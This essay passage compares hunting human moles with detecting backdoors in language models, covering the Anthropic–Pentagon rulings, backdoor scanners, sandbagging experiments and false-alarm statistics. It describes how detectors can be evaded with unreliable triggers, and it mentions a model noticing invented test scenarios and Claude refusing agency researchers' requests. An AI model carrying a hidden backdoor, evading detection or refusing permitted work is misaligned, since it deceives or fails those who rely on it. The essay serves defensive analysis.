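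The court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under the law it relied on. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The judge thought it was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The timing also counted against the government, because Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth had ordered the outcome, and two days later he told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

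One part of the government's argument is stronger than this result suggests. The court noted that nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the department's tests would find any vulnerability the company introduced. That was a fair conclusion on the evidence it had, but the AuditBench results give little reason to be so sure that ordinary testing would find a backdoor the developer had planted.

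But the same doubt applies to every developer, so it isn't evidence against Anthropic in particular. The public dispute is hardly evidence of sabotage either. It may suggest a motive, but a company planning secret sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract and avoid attention. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so accepting the department's terms would not have removed the suspicion. Brian Kelley was in a similar position with the FBI.

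### The second ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Companies challenge designations under that law in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld this one by two votes to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's finding of "ample support".

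The second law is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product or introduce unwanted functions. The majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

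By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

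The majority also relied on two incidents. Steptoe describes them as Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The California court had read them differently. The court said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. It also said that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to another supplier, and that Anthropic's chief executive then told the department the company had no objection.

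Neither incident involved a hidden change. The person who asked can see a refusal, whereas the hypothetical adviser always provides a memorandum. The refusals do support the narrower worry that Claude might not do something the department needs in an emergency. A government may reasonably choose another supplier for that reason, and the California court agreed that the department was free to do so. The appeals court's ruling therefore settles little about sabotage, although the label "supply-chain risk" is likely to make people think of it.

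National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says that Anthropic remains under the designation upheld in Washington, so defence contractors may still have to remove Claude from their work for the department. A permanent injunction blocks the other designation, which the California court struck down. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

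### No known backdoor in a widely used model

Apparently no one has publicly reported finding a deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used language model. Scanners and red-teamers have found only backdoors that researchers planted for them to find. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a real case of suspected tampering, but the evidence points towards an accident.

| | Grok | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude |
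|---|---|---|---|
| What the concern was about | System prompt | Weights | Weights, and control after delivery |
| Evidence of a fault | Off-topic answers, then xAI's admission | Higher rate of insecure code | None of tampering |
| Deliberate tampering | Confirmed by xAI | Not established | Not established |
| Time to public notice | Under 21 hours | About 10 months from release | Nothing to date |

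The public record therefore contains only one confirmed case of model tampering with a known time to discovery, and the tampering was to a system prompt. Averaging that time with R1's ten months would be meaningless, because nobody knows whether R1 was compromised.

The lack of known cases in weights could mean that nobody has planted a backdoor in a major model, or that such backdoors take a long time to find. Suppose one widely used model has had a backdoor for two years, and backdoors take as long to find on average as Ames did, about eight years and five months. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, the chance that nobody would have found it yet is 79 percent. With ten such models, the chance that all ten would still be undetected falls to about 9 percent. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against a large number of backdoors that are no harder to find than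 Ames was, but almost none against a single one.

Widely used chatbots have also existed only since late 2022. A backdoor planted then would be discovered in 2031 if it went undetected for as long as Ames did, or in the 2040s if it went undetected for as long as Hanssen did. Developers will have withdrawn the model long before either date.

Even a successful search might not add to the public record. A provider that found a backdoor in its own closed model could replace the model without disclosing why. An intelligence service that found one in a rival's model might keep it secret in order to use it. A tester who sees a slanted answer may record it, usually correctly, as a bias or a bug.

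## What the two kinds of search share and where they differ

The table compares the main searches for corrupted people and models. A dash means the measure does not apply, and "unknown" means there is no reliable figure.

| Case | Method | What started the search | Corrupted advisers found | Innocent ones accused | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONETOL | Review of personnel files | A defector's claims | 1, already dismissed | About 6 by name, over 40 investigated | About 15 years |
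| Ames | Access lists and bank records | Arrests of Soviet sources | 1 | At least 1 | About 8 years 5 months |
| Hanssen | Access lists, then outside information | Lost sources and operations | 1 | At least 1 | About 21 years |
| FBI screening, 2002 | Polygraph | No lead | 0 | Up to about 10 | – |
| Guillaume | Vetting, then old radio messages | A routine security check | 1 | Unknown | Almost 18 years |
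| Montes | Matching of leads | Signs of a Cuban agent | 1 | Unknown | Almost 17 years |
| Rocha | Undercover agent | Undisclosed information | 1 | Unknown | At least 42 years |
| Microsoft's scanner | Search for triggers | An experiment | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | – |
| AuditBench | Questioning by an AI agent | An experiment | 58% of runs with the best tool | No clean models included | – |
| Sandbagging game | Questioning, then retraining | An experiment | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | – |
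| Grok | Reading the system prompt | Off-topic answers | 1 | None known | Under 21 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Comparison of code quality | CrowdStrike's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude | Pentagon risk assessment | A contract dispute | 0 | 1, without evidence of tampering | – |

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only from the experiments with planted secrets, and those experiments cannot show how long a real backdoor would go unnoticed.

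The counts of innocent suspects are probably too low. Suspects such as Kelley and Karlow became publicly known through official inquiries and an act of Congress, but an officer who was quietly passed over for promotion may never learn that suspicion was the reason.

### How far to trust a record of no false alarms

Microsoft's scanner has the best record in the table, but 13 clean models are too few to say much about its false alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models, the chance that it passes 13 in a row is (1 − *f*)¹³. This chance falls to 5 percent when

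*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

At 95 percent confidence, the false alarm rate could therefore be as high as 20.6 percent. Suppose a government scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. At the measured detection rate of 87 percent, the scanner would find about 9 of them. At a false alarm rate of 20.6 percent, it would also flag about 2,060 clean models. Its precision would then be 9/2,069, or 0.4 percent, about the same as the polygraph's at its sensitive threshold.

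Testing more clean models would lower the limit, provided that the scanner went on flagging none of them.

| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Highest false alarm rate at 95% confidence | False alarms among 10,000 models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 2,060 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rates may be close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false positives are unlikely because the scanner flags a model only if a candidate string greatly changes its behaviour, which should seldom happen in a clean model. But Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge for other detectors throughout the TrojAI programme, partly because clean models had learned accidental associations that looked like backdoors.

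Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example from small models, using a method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of ordinary fine-tuned models. At first the method flagged two of six clean models because of differences in how they had been fine-tuned. Once corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. However, by the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner, six clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to 39 percent.

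A tester would also have trouble finding 3,000 suitable models. Public repositories contain more than enough, but nobody can guarantee that those models have no backdoors. A laboratory could fine-tune 3,000 copies of a model it trusts, but the copies would be so similar that testing them would amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

### Evidence that anyone can rerun

Even at low precision, a flag from the scanner is more useful than a failed polygraph test, because it comes with a string of text that can be tested. Anyone who has the model can ask it the same questions with and without the string in front and compare the answers. A polygraph session can't be repeated exactly, so examiners can only reread the chart, and they may disagree about it. In 1993, the FBI's specialists disagreed with the examiner who had passed Ames in 1986.

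Part of a trigger can be enough for an auditor to start with. In one of Khilar's examples, the planted trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method returned "ledger". Khilar expects an auditor could try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. The recovered string may also look quite different from the trigger. For two of Microsoft's Llama models, Bullwinkel and colleagues list a best candidate that was little more than a vertical bar and the beginning of an ordinary question, but it set off the hidden response every time.

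The supplier can run the same test and dispute the result, whereas Kelley could not rerun the reasoning that had put him at the top of the FBI's list. Checking a model is also much faster than investigating a person. If a reviewer needed an hour for each of the 2,060 false alarms, the work would take one person about a year. The same number of employees would spend a combined 2,000 years or so under investigation if each case lasted 357 days, the FBI's average for an unresolved polygraph test.

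Rerunning a trigger mainly rules out flukes. A harmless instruction that a clean model has memorised will also work every time, so somebody still has to judge whether the string is malicious. A working trigger also doesn't identify who planted it. The ministry should be careful about publishing one, because anybody could then use it on any copy of the model still running.

In the case of the hypothetical foreign ministry adviser, investigators would have only a difference in averages across hundreds of memoranda, and no such string. They could repeat the comparison as often as they liked and still disagree about what the difference meant.

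### Freezing and copying an adviser

Investigators can store a model's weights, system prompt and documents, and test the same adviser a year later. A person changes between tests, sometimes because of them. Montes said her interview in 1986 taught her to hide her opinions. A model restored from stored files has no memory of the previous test. Hanssen followed the investigation on the FBI's computers, but a model can do this only if somebody gives it access to the investigators' notes.

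Testers can run many copies of a model at once and experiment on them in ways that would damage the original. In the sandbagging game, for example, investigators learned most by retraining the models, which was safe because they could discard the altered copies.

Stored copies also let a ministry keep searching a model after it stops using it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Whenever a better scanner appeared, the ministry could scan every model it had ever used, and review a model's old memoranda if the scan found signs of a backdoor. With a closed model, the provider would have to keep the copy. Human moles who retired undetected left no comparable copy for later investigators to examine.

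But copying also spreads a flaw. Suppose 1,000 offices each have their own human adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted. On average, one office gets corrupted advice, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. If all the offices instead use the same model, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted, the average is still one office, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them get corrupted advice at once. An office that doubted a memorandum could not get an independent opinion by asking another copy of the model.

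Finding the flaw once does remove it from every office, whereas arresting Ames did nothing to stop Hanssen.

A weakness in the scanner also applies to all the copies. Three runs of one scanner on the same weights would miss mostly the same backdoors, because each run would look for the same signs. Another run might occasionally find a backdoor that earlier runs missed, since the scanner samples some of its leaked texts at random.

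Using different scanners should help more. In the TrojAI programme, combining detectors from several research teams worked better than combining those from one team. However, Reese and colleagues add that the results of combining detectors varied on models held back for a final check.

Different detectors can still have a weakness in common. The top four in one TrojAI contest separated clean language models from backdoored ones perfectly. When the researchers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time, the results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An attacker might therefore escape some detectors by planting a backdoor that sometimes fails. In an earlier contest, though, with models that answered questions about a text, unreliable triggers made little difference.

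An almost blind trust in its own agents also weakened the FBI's several studies of the lost operations, according to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*.

### Leaks leave losses, but slanted advice may not

Ames betrayed more than 100 intelligence operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. Investigators could work back from the ones that failed. A model with access to email or the web could also leak secrets, and network logs might provide a similar trail.

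If an adviser only slants advice, the ministry may never notice a loss, because after it waits, it can't see what would have happened if it had acted. The slant may show up as a pattern over many crises, but a government has too few of them. Suppose an official recommends waiting in 60 percent of crises with State X and in 50 percent of comparable crises with other countries. An investigator would need almost 400 crises of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At four crises a year with State X, that would take nearly a century.

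The same arithmetic applies to a model's real memoranda, but in an afternoon investigators can have the model write 800 more about invented crises. An official asked to do this would become suspicious long before he finished, though the model might also detect that the crises were invented.

Slanted policy advice was also relatively hard to find inside a model. Haselhorst and colleagues planted four backdoors in otherwise similar models and looked for each one by comparing the model with an imitator.

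| Planted behaviour | Ranking quality, top ten | Prompts that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 | 204 |
| Answering racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.54 | 10.4 |
| Flirting with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Slanting policy advice for federal employees | 0.32 | 7.0 |

All the figures use the direction score, and the last column is in standard deviations above harmless prompts. The policy slant came last on both measures. One possible reason is that its trigger required two conditions to be met together. Another is that slanted advice is closer to a normal answer than a sudden quotation from Voldemort. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the hypothetical adviser would have both advantages.

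### Informants

Moles were often exposed by someone in the rival service. Golitsyn provided the lead to Orlov, and Yurchenko the lead to Howard. Royden credits Goleniewski with exposing Blake, Felfe and Harry Houghton, a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. Nosenko identified another Admiralty spy, William Vassall. Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk in Soviet military intelligence, defected in Canada in 1945 with documents that revealed extensive Soviet spying there.

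An officer of State X's intelligence service could expose a backdoor in the same way, because somebody has to write the poisoned memoranda, buy the web domains or break into the developer's systems. But fewer people may know about a backdoor than about a mole. A service has to keep meeting a mole, reading his reports and often paying him, so more of its officers may learn about him over the years. Once a backdoor is in place, nobody needs to contact the model again, and the people who planted it can destroy their files.

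People outside the rival service might also help. An employee of the developer could notice a dataset that nobody had ordered, much as a colleague noticed that Ames was living beyond his salary. Police or a friendly intelligence service could seize the attacker's computers and find the poisoned examples. Microsoft's method of making a model reproduce its training data can already recover some of this evidence, since the reproduced text may contain the trigger. But that text is more like a captured document than an informant, because it doesn't reveal who wrote it.

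A tip about a model would be easier to use than most of Golitsyn's tips. If a defector said that a crisis with State X was the trigger, testers could start checking the claim the same day. Even a vaguer tip would help, since Lamerton and Roger's auditor started getting revealing answers once it had the politician's name.

The rival service could exploit this by sending a false tip about a sound model. Even if tests found nothing, the ministry could not be sure the tip was false, because tests can miss a real backdoor. Angleton still suspected Murphy for a similar reason, even after Angleton's own staff had cleared him. A ministry that discarded its adviser because of such a tip would have let State X choose which model the ministry used.

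An informant would be no help if the slant was an accident. For example, if DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a side effect of its political training, perhaps no one knew about it beforehand.

### What a false accusation costs

CIA officers lost jobs and promotions because of the agency's false accusations in the 1960s. The accusations also damaged morale and kept Nosenko in isolation for years. Congress later compensated some of the victims, but this could not make up for the intelligence that the CIA had failed to collect.

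A model withdrawn by mistake has no career to lose, and the ministry can reinstall it the day after discovering the scanner's error. Until then, officials are without an adviser they may depend on. They may get worse advice from its replacement or have to write memoranda themselves in the middle of a crisis. If many offices use the same model, the withdrawal affects them all at once.

A false positive does most of its lasting harm to the developer and its staff. Customers may assume sabotage even if the ministry has not alleged it, and a small company could lose most of its business before anyone corrects the error. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that false positives can be burdensome to handle.

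An accusation against a model can also lead to accusations against people. If the ministry believes someone altered the weights, it will ask who had access, and the developer will produce a list of employees like the list of 198 people at the CIA. Investigators may then look into their foreign relatives, debts and politics. If the scanner was wrong, everyone on the list is innocent.

### Whether to act on weaker evidence against a model

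A simple rule shows why a ministry might accept weaker evidence against a model than against an official. Let *p* be the chance that the flagged adviser is corrupted and *b* the chance that its replacement is. Let *L* be the harm that a corrupted adviser would do and *C* the full cost of replacing one, including the harm to the accused. Keeping the adviser has an expected cost of *pL*, and replacing it costs *C* + *bL*. The ministry should replace it if

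*p* > *b* + *C*/*L*

Suppose that *b* is 0.1 percent, and that a corrupted adviser would do 100 times as much harm as replacing a model but four times as much as dismissing an official. The ministry should then replace a model if the chance of corruption is above 1.1 percent, and dismiss an official if it is above 25.1 percent. A flag with a precision of 8 percent would justify replacing the model but would fall far short of justifying the official's dismissal.

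The same rule limits how far the threshold can fall. At the scanner's worst-case precision of 0.4 percent, replacing a flagged model would reduce the chance of corruption by only about 0.3 percentage points. That would be worthwhile only if the harm from a corrupted model were at least about 300 times *C*, the cost of replacing it. The ministry would also have to withdraw a fifth of its models, and *C* would rise as good replacements ran out.

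The formula leaves out further objections. Officials will stop taking alarms seriously after seeing hundreds prove false, and the CIA became reluctant to look for moles at all after HONETOL. A rival could also learn what kinds of strings set off the scanner and put harmless examples on web pages that developers collect for training, so that sound models fail the test. A low threshold also gives officials an easy pretext for removing a supplier they dislike. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and a doubtful scan would have made the retaliation harder to prove.

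These objections are weaker against steps that are easy to take and reverse. The ministry could rerun a suspicious string after a single flag, and use another developer's model for questions about State X while it investigates. It should ask for much better evidence before cancelling a contract. To accuse an employee of the developer, it would need evidence about that person, such as access logs and payments, because it can't tell from a backdoor, even one that works every time, which of the people who could have planted it did.
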